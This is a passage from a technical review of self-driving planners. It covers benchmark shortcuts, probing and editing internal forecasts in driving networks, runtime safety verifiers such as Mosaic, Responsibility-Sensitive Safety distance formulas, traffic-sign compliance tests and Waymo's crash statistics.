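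TerraZero's collision rate is a tenth of CAT-K's, but its simulated drivers stray about four times as far from the recorded paths. Some of that distance is probably due to different destinations, since in a related set of tests TerraZero's drivers started from recorded positions but headed for random destinations. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s for eight seconds and reaches a junction halfway through. If it goes straight on where the recorded driver turned right, its average error is about 14 metres, even if it drives exactly as a person would on that route. The minADE metric uses the average error of the closest of 32 simulations, so it remains large only when none of them takes the recorded turn.

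The destination cannot fully explain such errors. Plain self-play and HR-PPO take their goals from the recordings and still have errors above 12 metres, probably because they drive faster than the recorded drivers. minADE therefore combines differences in route, pace and convention, so a large value does not show that a planner has adopted a convention people would find strange. Nor does the low collision rate show that TerraZero's conventions are familiar ones, because TerraZero controls all the road users in this test, and drivers who share a private convention would avoid each other just as well.

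### Self-play on nuPlan and on real roads

DriveRL also has a self-play version, in which the network drives up to ten other vehicles as well as the ego vehicle. Its mean score over the six nuPlan settings is 93.11, against 93.01 for the ordinary version without search. Three variants with random disturbances or other additions to the training scored between 92.2 and 92.4. The Xiaomi team attributes the lack of improvement to nuPlan, where the other vehicles follow IDM or a recording, so a planner gains nothing from training with drivers who respond more naturally.

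This explanation is plausible, because planners specialise in the traffic they train with. In the experiments with 30 minutes of human data, planners trained only among replayed human drivers caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with that traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. Real drivers respond to the self-driving car, so the Xiaomi team uses self-play for the version that drives on roads.

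That version trained on Xiaomi's own recordings, which again supplied only the starting scenes and goals. The training mixed accurate object positions with the less accurate output of the car's perception system. In the car, separate modules detect objects, map the lanes and supply the route, and DriveRL chooses the path and speed. The team has put DriveRL in a small fleet and shown it driving on a crowded city street. *DriveZero* does not report the distance driven or the number of human interventions, and it does not compare the two versions on the road.

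The case for using self-play in deployment therefore depends on an argument about what nuPlan's traffic lacks. Because of the same limitation, a harmful convention learned in self-play would go unnoticed in nuPlan, since neither an IDM vehicle nor a recorded one reacts like a driver who expected to go first. Comparing the two versions among human drivers, perhaps first in a driving simulator, could show whether self-play makes DriveRL easier or harder for people to deal with.

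## Testing whether a planner notices the vehicle that matters

Two planners can get the same benchmark score using different information. One may slow down because of a pedestrian at the kerb, and the other because the car was already slowing when the scene began. Their scores differ only when those two cues indicate different actions. To tell such planners apart, researchers change an input, a road user or some numbers inside the network, and check whether the plan changes as it should.

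### High scores without seeing the traffic

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small planning network that they call an impractical toy. It used no camera images, only 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. In open-loop tests, its plans were on average 0.29 metres from the human path, against 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, which both use cameras. VAD's plans had slightly fewer collisions, but the difference was two or three samples out of 4,819. The command also contained part of the answer, because the benchmark sets it from where the recorded car went over the next three seconds.

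Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, calculated that 73.9% of the nuScenes dataset is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. When they gave the planner VAD blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed input while keeping the original images raised the error to 3.19 metres. The cameras did make some difference, since blank images raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%.

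The car's own motion can still be a useful input. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares planners with and without it in nuPlan's replayed traffic. An imitation-trained transformer's score fell from 61.25 to 54.76 when the car's motion was added, which fits the causal confusion described earlier. A planner trained by reinforcement learning improved from 78.79 to 90.38 with the same input. This planner drives during training, so a shortcut that causes crashes lowers its reward.

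NAVSIM and Bench2Drive were meant to be harder to pass this way. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested them with DrivoR, a camera-based planner, by replacing its camera input with stored features from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features can show the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not the current traffic.

| Test | Cameras | Memory and own motion | Own motion only |
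|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2, hard scenes | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

On NAVSIM, the car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the human driver had begun to brake, and the memory supplies the crossing or junction ahead. The planner without cameras also drives more slowly, which avoids most conflicts in a four-second test. Bench2Drive routes are much longer and start from a standstill, so the initial motion provides no such clue. A high NAVSIM score is therefore poor evidence that DrivoR responds to traffic, though these results do not show that it ignores traffic when it has cameras.

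### Deleting irrelevant road users

Forecasters can rely on the wrong cues too. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each recorded scene and mark every road user that might influence the self-driving car. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13% of road users did. The researchers then deleted all the others and reran several forecasters. The car's correct path stayed the same, but the forecast error changed by 25% to 38%.

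That figure includes improvements as well as deteriorations. The average error of the forecaster MultiPath++ rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because 43% of its forecasts got better. The typical change in a single scene was 0.141 metres, much larger than the rise in the average.

Roelofs and colleagues found that, averaged over all the models, deleting the relevant road users changed the error by 0.145 metres and deleting all the irrelevant ones changed it by 0.131. Deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones changed it by 0.051. The models therefore gave more weight to the relevant road users, but the many irrelevant ones together had almost as much effect.

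Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes. The models may have overfitted to details such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or they may handle nearly empty scenes badly because such scenes were rare in training. Some forecasts broke the rules of the road after the other cars were removed, which suggests that the models used those cars to infer where the road ran, even though they had a map. The labels are also imperfect. In a queue of five cars, the labellers only had to mark the one directly ahead, although braking by the front car would eventually affect the self-driving car too.

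More training data made the models less sensitive. Randomly deleting some stationary road users during training also made them less sensitive. For one version of MultiPath++, it reduced the typical change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and made ordinary forecasts more accurate.

### Reading forecasts inside the network

Deletion tests measure only the output. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks inside three networks for forecasts of where other vehicles will go: a behaviour-cloning planner trained on up to 80,000 scenes, a self-play planner trained on up to 10,000, and SMART, the token-based traffic model.

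Their tool is the linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that the network computes for another vehicle. For each possible answer $l$, the probe calculates

$$\text{score}_l = w_l \cdot h + b_l$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. Only the weights $w_l$ and $b_l$ are trained, and the driving network stays fixed. Because the probe can do so little by itself, a correct answer suggests that the information was already present in $h$ in a usable form.

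The probe predicts which cell of an 8 by 8 grid, centred on the ego vehicle, the other vehicle will occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. The grid is 100 metres across, so each cell measures 12.5 by 12.5 metres. A second set of probes predicts the ego vehicle's future position in the same way, which reveals its plan. Jeon and colleagues also trained probes on the networks' raw inputs and subtracted those probes' accuracy to measure what each network had added.

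More data stopped helping the behaviour-cloning planner after about 10,000 scenes. For forecasts one second ahead, its advantage over the raw inputs in F1 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) rose from 0.020 with 100 scenes to 0.070 with 10,000, then fell to 0.061 with 80,000. Its rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 18.3% to 7.3% by 10,000 scenes and no further. The self-play planner collided in only 2.3% of cases after 10,000 scenes, although its four-second forecasts were no better than those from the raw inputs, so good driving in this simulator evidently did not require forecasting that far ahead.

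With more data, the behaviour-cloning and self-play planners also concentrated more on vehicles that would be close a second later and less on distant ones. But they did not separate nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away, a distinction that matters at a junction, where one car may have just cleared the ego vehicle's path and another may be about to enter it.

Jeon and colleagues then removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 test scenes. When all the other vehicles were removed, the planners left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should have been easier. They may have been using other cars as a guide to the road, or empty scenes may have been too rare in training, and either problem would matter on an empty street at night. Performance fell less in planners trained on more data, which fits both explanations.

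### One second before a collision

To find out when the networks registered a dangerous vehicle, Jeon and colleagues examined simulated drives that ended in a collision. For each grid cell they compared the probability from the probe shortly before the crash, $w$, with its average over whole drives, $a$:

$$\frac{w-a}{a}$$

If a cell has an average probability of 0.04 and rises to 0.10 before the crash, the result is 1.5, an increase of 150%.

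For the behaviour-cloning planner, the signal was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds before impact. It became strong around the ego vehicle mainly in the last second (ten steps). The self-play planner showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too few cases to analyse.

One second is too late at ordinary city speeds. A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, covers about 14 metres in that time. If it brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is

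$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 16 \text{ metres},$$

where $a$ is now the braking rate. Even with no delay, it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 18 km/h. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would hit at about 31 km/h. A signal two seconds before impact would leave 28 metres, enough to stop with a delay of up to 0.8 seconds.

The evidence about timing is limited in two ways. The sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out every drive in which the signal rose early and the planner braked in time. Late recognition may be common in crashes but not in driving generally, and comparing crashes with near misses would help to show whether late recognition contributes to crashes. The probe is also weak. For the behaviour-cloning planner, its F1 for other vehicles stayed below 0.10, while the probe for the ego vehicle's own plan exceeded 0.50. The network could encode an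 earlier warning in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

### Changing the forecast to see whether the plan follows

A probe can find information that the planner never uses. Jeon and colleagues therefore edited the forecast inside the network. They took the numbers $g_o$ that represent another vehicle in an early layer and added the probe's weights for a chosen cell $l$:

$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_l^s$$

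Here $S$ is the set of forecast times and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, which pushes the network's forecast for that vehicle towards cell $l$. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a probe on a later layer shows whether the ego vehicle's plan has changed.

In some scenes, the researchers moved the other vehicle's forecast into the ego vehicle's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others, they replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one. The table gives the number of cases in which the plan responded as intended.

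| Model | Forecast moved into the path | Wrong forecast corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Self-play | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

These results are good evidence that the plans depend on the internal forecasts, because nothing else in the scene changed. But 59 cases are too few to rank the models, since an observed success rate of 61% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 72%. The evidence on corrected forecasts is even more limited.

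The results also do not show that better forecasts would prevent crashes, because Jeon and colleagues used a probe to read the altered plan and did not have the car drive it in the simulator. The grid is also coarse. A cell 12.5 metres wide can hold three lanes, so a plan could move out of another car's way without leaving its cell. In a few examples, Jeon and colleagues inserted a random forecast instead. In some the plan hardly changed, and in one it became a zigzag. Repeating this control in every scene would show how many of the successes came from the content of the forecast and how many from disturbing the network.

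Whether a response counted as a success also depended on what the experimenters expected. The behaviour-cloning planner changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15. In some of those failures the car behind had sped up, and a careful human driver might not have responded either. The two planners are small networks, and their scenes had no traffic lights. The probes covered only vehicles, so the study provides no evidence about pedestrians or cyclists.

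### Adding hazards and switching off features

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to planners that use cameras. It edited real nuScenes images to add hazards, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging into the car's path, and ran seven planners on 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. Every planner's path entered the hazard area in more than 78% of the edited scenes. Impromptu VLA changed its plans the most, by 2.2 metres on average, but still entered the area in 79%, so checking only whether the plan changed would have overrated it.

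DrivoR did worst, at 92%, despite its NAVSIM score of 93.7. Differences between the two datasets may partly explain this. The test is also open-loop, so it does not show whether a planner would have corrected its path a moment later.

Two studies use sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a small number of active features, each ideally representing one thing. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) found that features for a car ahead influenced one planner's estimate of whether it was obeying traffic lights. Cars often queue at red lights, so a car ahead is usually a useful cue, but there is none when the self-driving car arrives first. In another planner, removing the rear camera did not change the features. Motzkus and Bernhard also report that switching off features linked to errors improved driving scores without retraining.

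Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of edit in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They changed traffic lights and stop signs in the images and found features that responded consistently. Strengthening single features then predictably changed the planned path or braking. The image, including its interactions with the other inputs, accounted for about a third of the variation in the features. The route command and the car's past motion accounted for the rest. The image's share depends on which commands and motions they tried, so it is not a general measure of how much the planner relies on its camera.

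### Running these tests before release

A developer could begin by checking the test itself. If a planner with blank or remembered images scores almost as well as the full system, the test says little about how the system handles traffic. The next step is to edit scenes in which the right response is clear. For the left turn from the first section, the edits might be these:

| Edit | Expected change in the plan |
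|---|---|
| Delete the oncoming car | Go sooner, if the pedestrian stays put |
| Delete a parked car two streets away | None |
| Make the oncoming car arrive two seconds earlier | Wait |
| Have the pedestrian start to cross | Wait, or stop before the crossing if already turning |

*CounterScene* (2026) chooses such edits automatically. It looks for the one road user whose behaviour keeps a scene safe, such as a driver who yields, and changes that behaviour while a learned model moves everyone else. The test runs in a closed loop, so a late response by the planner affects what happens next.

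The developer should record when the plan changes as well as whether it does. For a stationary hazard, the latest safe moment to respond is

$$t = \frac{v}{2a} + t_{\text{delay}}$$

before the car would reach it. With braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, that is about 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.6 seconds at 100 km/h. A planner that responds correctly but later than this has failed the test.

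Probes are most useful after a failure. If inserting the correct forecast fixes the plan, the forecast is the likely fault. If the plan stays wrong, the developer should look at how the planner uses the forecast. Any repair needs a new closed-loop test, because a feature that causes errors in one scene may be useful in another. Some edited scenes should stay out of the training data, or the planner may learn the edits themselves. Even if a planner passes 300 independent edits without a failure, its true failure rate on edits of that kind could still be as high as 1%.

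## Adding rules and safety checks to a learned planner

A learned planner that passes every test before release can still choose a dangerous trajectory on the road, so engineers often add explicit checks that run while the car drives. A hand-written score can rank several proposed trajectories, and a veto can reject any that break a fixed limit. A simpler planner can also take over from the learned one, or the car can stop.

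Ranking alone can help a lot, as Flow Planner's gain from rule-based refinement showed. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) adds a language-model planner's plan to the proposals of a rule-based planner and ranks them all with one hand-written score. The rule-based planner also proposes paths along neighbouring lanes, including lanes with oncoming traffic. When it detects a blockage, it lowers the penalties for driving against traffic or leaving the drivable area, because otherwise a broken-down lorry could hold the car up indefinitely.

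The weights in such a score determine how much risk the car takes to make progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds refinement and a feasibility test to VAD, the camera-based planner. On 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and the driving score rose by 13.6 points. In a smaller test on 36 routes, removing the feasibility test raised collisions from 10 to 17. Removing the term for progress cut collisions to 2, but the car completed an average of 58% of each route instead of 75%.

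A simpler planner can substitute well for a learned one. One of the textbook planners that Look tested scores 90.0 in nuPlan's replayed traffic, only 2.8 points below PDM-Closed, even though it does not use a copy of the benchmark's formula to choose trajectories. On the hard scenes with IDM traffic, it scores 79.3, about four points above PDM-Closed. But if the substitute works from the same list of objects as the learned planner, it cannot avoid a pedestrian missing from that list.

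### Mosaic

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, April 2026) combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive\*, a learned planner that already includes some rule-based post-processing. At every time step, the system works as follows:

1. Each planner proposes a trajectory.
2. A shared verifier assumes that other road users keep their current velocity. It rejects a proposal if the ego vehicle would cause a collision within two seconds.
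3. A hand-written score ranks the proposals that remain.
4. If neither proposal passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

The score multiplies penalties for collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and standing still by

$$\frac{7T + 5P + 2C}{14},$$

where $T$, $P$ and $C$ are grades from 0 to 1 for time to collision, progress and comfort. Suppose that both proposals are comfortable and incur no penalties. A cautious one with grades of 1 for time to collision and 0.6 for progress scores 0.86. A faster one with 0.5 and 1 scores 0.75, so the car follows the cautious one.

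The table separates the effect of the verifier from the effect of having two planners, on nuPlan's 1,118 scenes with IDM traffic.

| Configuration | Score | Collisions caused | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive\*, original | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with shared verifier | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
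| FlowDrive\* with shared verifier | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners with shared verifier | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The verifier accounts for the drop in collisions, and adding a second planner does not reduce them further. The original planners have a similar check, but it works only below 5 m/s and brakes half as hard. The second planner raises the score and leaves fewer scenes with a score of zero, because one planner often has an acceptable plan when the other does not. Both proposals failed in only 0.12% of time steps. Le Large and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 remaining collisions to flaws in the benchmark, such as a car that starts the scene about to crash. They attribute four to the constant-velocity forecast or noisy object positions, and two to nuPlan assigning fault to the wrong vehicle.

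The combination helps most on InterPlan, where it scores 54.10, against 42.68 for PDM-Closed and 44.05 for FlowDrive\*. In the ten scenes with crashed cars, both planners score zero on their own and the combination scores 29.80. The system chooses between the planners again at every step, so one may steer the car into a position from which the other can get past the wreck, though Le Large and colleagues do not trace how it happened. A score of 29.80 requires success in at least three of the ten scenes, which shows that the effect exists, but ten scenes are too few to estimate its size well. In construction zones the combination scores only 17.85, no better than FlowDrive\* alone.

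### Learned planners that lead without added checks

TerraZero and DriveRL, the planners trained by reinforcement learning, match or beat these scores without a rule-based planner to help them.

| Planner | nuPlan, replayed traffic | nuPlan, IDM traffic | InterPlan, 80 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |
| TerraZero | – | 94.19 | 70.87 |
| DriveRL | 95.16 | 94.25 | – |
| DriveRL with search | 95.54 | 94.53 | – |

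The differences on ordinary scenes are too small to matter. TerraZero has a large lead on InterPlan, almost 17 points, but it had trained on the kinds of hazard InterPlan tests, while Mosaic's two planners were built for nuPlan. Training on a type of hazard evidently helps more than combining two planners that both handle it badly.

These results do not show that checks are unnecessary. *TerraZero* reports a score of 99.02 for avoiding at-fault collisions on nuPlan's ordinary scenes, which means at least 11 scenes had such a collision. Because there are so few, and faults in the benchmark cause some of them, this test could hardly show whether a verifier would make TerraZero safer. TerraZero causes collisions more often on InterPlan, which leaves more room for improvement. Researchers could test TerraZero inside Mosaic, which can use any planner that outputs a trajectory.

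DriveRL's search in *DriveZero* uses the training reward, so as a safety check it omits any rule that the reward omits, such as stopping at a red light. A separate check is most useful where its assumptions differ from the planner's.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mosaic's verifier assumes constant velocity, so it does not protect the car against the driver ahead braking hard a moment later. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) covers this case by assuming the worst behaviour within fixed limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours, so showing a rate a thousand times lower would take roughly 30 billion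 miles of driving, and any change to the software would restart the count.

Suppose a car at speed $v_r$ follows another at speed $v_f$. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time and $a_{\text{acc}}$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. After responding, the rear car brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$.

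The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming it accelerates as hard as it can. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached. The last is the front car's stopping distance. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder. The gap therefore shrinks until both have stopped, so it is enough to check that a gap remains at the end.

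Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car and at most 8 m/s² by the front car:

$$d_{\min} = 20 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.5^2 + \frac{21.5^2}{2 \times 4} - \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ m}.$$

Most of this gap comes from assuming the front car may brake twice as hard as the rear car. The table changes one assumption at a time.

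| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 14 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 63 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m |

### What RSS proves

RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time $\rho$, the rear car may do anything within its acceleration limit. It must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must stay still while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that it starts with a safe gap and the front car does not reverse or exceed its braking limit. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the formula guarantees that the required braking restores a safe gap or stops the car before a collision, so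 the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines a safe sideways distance in the same way as a safe distance along the lane. Two cars are in danger only if both distances are unsafe, so cars can pass each other in neighbouring lanes. If every car on a multi-lane road responds as required, no two cars collide. The planner can apply the rules to each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest limit, so the calculation stays fast in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, describes it as a control envelope, meaning that at a safe distance the planner may choose any acceleration or braking within the car's limits. A learned planner can therefore make all the ordinary driving decisions.

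Other rules cover cutting in, limited visibility and priority at junctions. One is that "right-of-way is given, not taken", so a car with priority must still brake for someone who has pulled out and cannot stop in time. Another requires the car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing a different one.

### What the gap costs in real traffic

At 20 m/s, 43 metres is a time gap of 2.2 seconds, close to the two-second rule that many drivers learn. People often drive closer, and the shortest time gap in the human driving data in *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) was 0.4 seconds, or 8 metres at this speed. The Intelligent Driver Model, with the settings used for PDM-Closed, has a target gap of 31 metres. A lane of five-metre cars at 20 m/s carries about 2,000 cars an hour with gaps of 31 metres and about 1,500 with gaps of 43.

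Long gaps also leave room for other drivers to cut in. Suppose one moves in 20 metres ahead at the same speed as the ego vehicle, 20 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it reaches a safe gap after just under two seconds, when it has slowed to about 16 m/s. To drive at 20 m/s again, it must let the gap grow to 43 metres, which leaves room for the next driver to cut in. Each time, the cars behind have to slow down too.

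Merging also becomes harder. In the earlier merging example, the ego vehicle needed a 25-metre gap to join traffic moving at 10 m/s from a ramp. At that speed, the RSS parameters above require almost 16 metres in front and the same behind, so the ego vehicle needs a gap of about 36 metres, including its own length. In the densest lane-change scenes of Hallgarten and colleagues, the simulator places cars at most 33 metres apart.

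Engineers can shorten the required safety distances by assuming that other drivers brake more gently, but the safety guarantee then covers fewer emergencies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these braking limits, because the limits determine what every driver may assume about the others.

### When the guarantee fails, and who gets the blame

The proof assumes the cars' true positions and speeds, but a real car has only estimates. Suppose the front car is travelling at 15 m/s and the sensors report 20 m/s. The car behind would keep the 43-metre gap calculated from the reported speed, but the true speed requires 54 metres, so it would be 11 metres too close. If perception misses the front car altogether, the car behind never applies the formula to it.

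Other drivers can also break the limits. A car that runs into a stationary lorry stops far more abruptly than brakes could stop it. In the worst case that RSS allows, an ego vehicle 43 metres behind would hit that car at about 50 km/h if it braked at the required 4 m/s², but could avoid the crash by braking at 8 m/s². On ice, the ego vehicle may be unable to reach even 4 m/s², so the parameters have to change with the weather.

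Even when all the assumptions about the ego vehicle hold, RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a crash. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop other cars from steering into it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, gives the example of a reckless cut-in, where the car behind is not responsible for the collision. The passengers in that car may still be hurt. A fleet could therefore follow RSS perfectly and still have many crashes, especially if its driving surprises other people.

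The rules for blame in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) do not always match human judgement. If a car pulls out from a side road and the car with priority could have braked in time but did not, RSS may blame only the car with priority. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* concedes that people would often also blame the driver who pulled out. Mobileye defends the rule on the grounds that it makes a self-driving car with priority more careful.

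### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates which situations could lead to a collision for any combination of actions within set limits. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* applies it to a car-following controller using

$$V = \max_u \min_d \inf_{t \ge 0} \bigl(x(t) - h\,v(t)\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the gap, $v$ the ego vehicle's speed and $h$ the shortest acceptable time gap. The ego vehicle chooses its actions $u$ to keep the gap large, while the car ahead chooses its actions $d$ to make it small. The expression after "inf" is the smallest margin that ever occurs. If $V$ is negative, the car ahead can force the gap below the limit whatever the ego vehicle does. An earlier version used a fixed distance instead of a time gap, which allowed uncomfortably short gaps at high speed.

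Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) fixes the car's response to danger in advance, so the car can check safety instantly with a formula. Reachability analysis considers every response the car could make, so it can allow situations that RSS forbids, but the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of road users. Both methods depend on the limits engineers set for other road users' behaviour.

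### Mobileye's combination of learning and rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a design in which reinforcement learning estimates the long-term value of manoeuvres such as following the car ahead or overtaking it on the left. Because the planner works with manoeuvres, it considers fewer than about 10,000 trajectories, however far ahead it looks. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) then limits which actions the car may take. To reduce the risk from sensing errors, at least two independent systems must be able to detect each object.

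Mobileye presents RSS as a layer that works with any method of choosing manoeuvres. To show that the RSS definitions match how a person would judge drivers' actions, the company applied them to 37 types of pre-crash situation, which cover about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles in the United States. The exercise did not test a car's driving. Mobileye also expects self-driving cars that follow RSS to be responsible for accidents a thousand times less often than human drivers. This forecast covers only accidents for which the self-driving car is to blame, so the total number of crashes could fall by much less.

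### Obeying traffic signs

RSS covers priority and safe distances but not most traffic signs, and a learned planner may not obey those signs. Sisask and colleagues found that their self-play planners had no incentive to stop at stop signs. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, September 2026) is a closed-loop test for 34 signs, with 5,800 scenes on road layouts from Moscow. In many scenes, breaking the rule would give the planner an advantage, for example because the shortest route runs through a no-entry sign. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

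The researchers tested planners as they were and again with hand-written rules for the signs, such as hard braking before a stop line.

| Planner | Success without sign rules | Success with sign rules |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| Basic planner trained with PPO | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation learning) | 5.9% | 67.3% |

The scores in the first column are low because these planners had no explicit information about the rules. They still matter because CaRL scores above 90 on nuPlan. The second column shows how much a few rules can raise these scores without retraining. Collisions also fell, from 21% to 13% of drives for CaRL.

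Planners can also learn the rules. Smirnova and colleagues retrained PlanT-2 on successful drives from the rule-following versions, and its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. When they hid the meaning of the signs from the retrained planner, success on a sample of scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so it was responding to the signs. It obeyed them in 96.6% of drives, but in about a quarter of all drives it obeyed the sign and did not reach its destination. It did worst at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, where compliance was about 81% and the right action depends on what other people do.

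The test gives planners the signs in structured form, so it leaves out errors in reading them. It also concentrates on one rule at a time, but rules can conflict on the road. According to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page, if an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must swerve into the next lane if that avoids a crash without causing another, even if swerving breaks the rules on lane markings. A system of checks therefore needs to rank its rules by priority.

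### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is the usual last resort, but a sudden stop can cause a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle makes an emergency stop from 20 m/s at 8 m/s², the rate Mosaic uses, and a driver 20 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The ego vehicle stops in 25 metres. The driver behind needs 53 metres to stop and has only 45, so the cars collide at about 36 km/h. If the ego vehicle braked at 4 m/s², the driver behind would have 70 metres and could stop in time.

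The harder stop is worth the risk of a rear-end collision if there really is a pedestrian ahead, but if the verifier reacted to a false detection, the stop created the only danger in the scene. Under RSS, the driver behind would usually be at fault, and nuPlan's score penalises only collisions that the ego vehicle causes, so neither discourages unnecessary stops much. Mosaic's emergency stop also skips the verifier, because the system has no other fallback.

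Where the car stops also matters, because driverless cars have blocked traffic by stopping, as the next section describes. In the left turn from the first section, a car already in the oncoming lane may be safer clearing the lane than braking, provided it can still stop before the crossing if the pedestrian steps out. The planner should therefore check that there is room to wait on the far side of the lane before the car enters it.

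## What driverless fleets show about decisions in real traffic

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. On its safety pages, Waymo reports about 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Over that distance, its cars had far fewer crashes than human drivers would be expected to have. But they also drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, sometimes after Waymo had installed a fix.

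### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash involving one of its cars, whoever is at fault. The table combines figures from Waymo's data page with those in its summary of the same period. The last two columns are approximate and are calculated from the first two.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
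|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |

Three serious crashes are too few for a precise rate. If the human baseline of 58 is right, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end. The estimate has changed little as the miles have grown. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports 92% after 170 million miles, and Quartz (2026) reports 94% after 220 million. The two estimates are not independent because their mileage totals overlap.

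A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56 million driverless miles found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The intersection figure matters most for planning, because a car has to judge gaps and priority there, as in an unprotected left turn.

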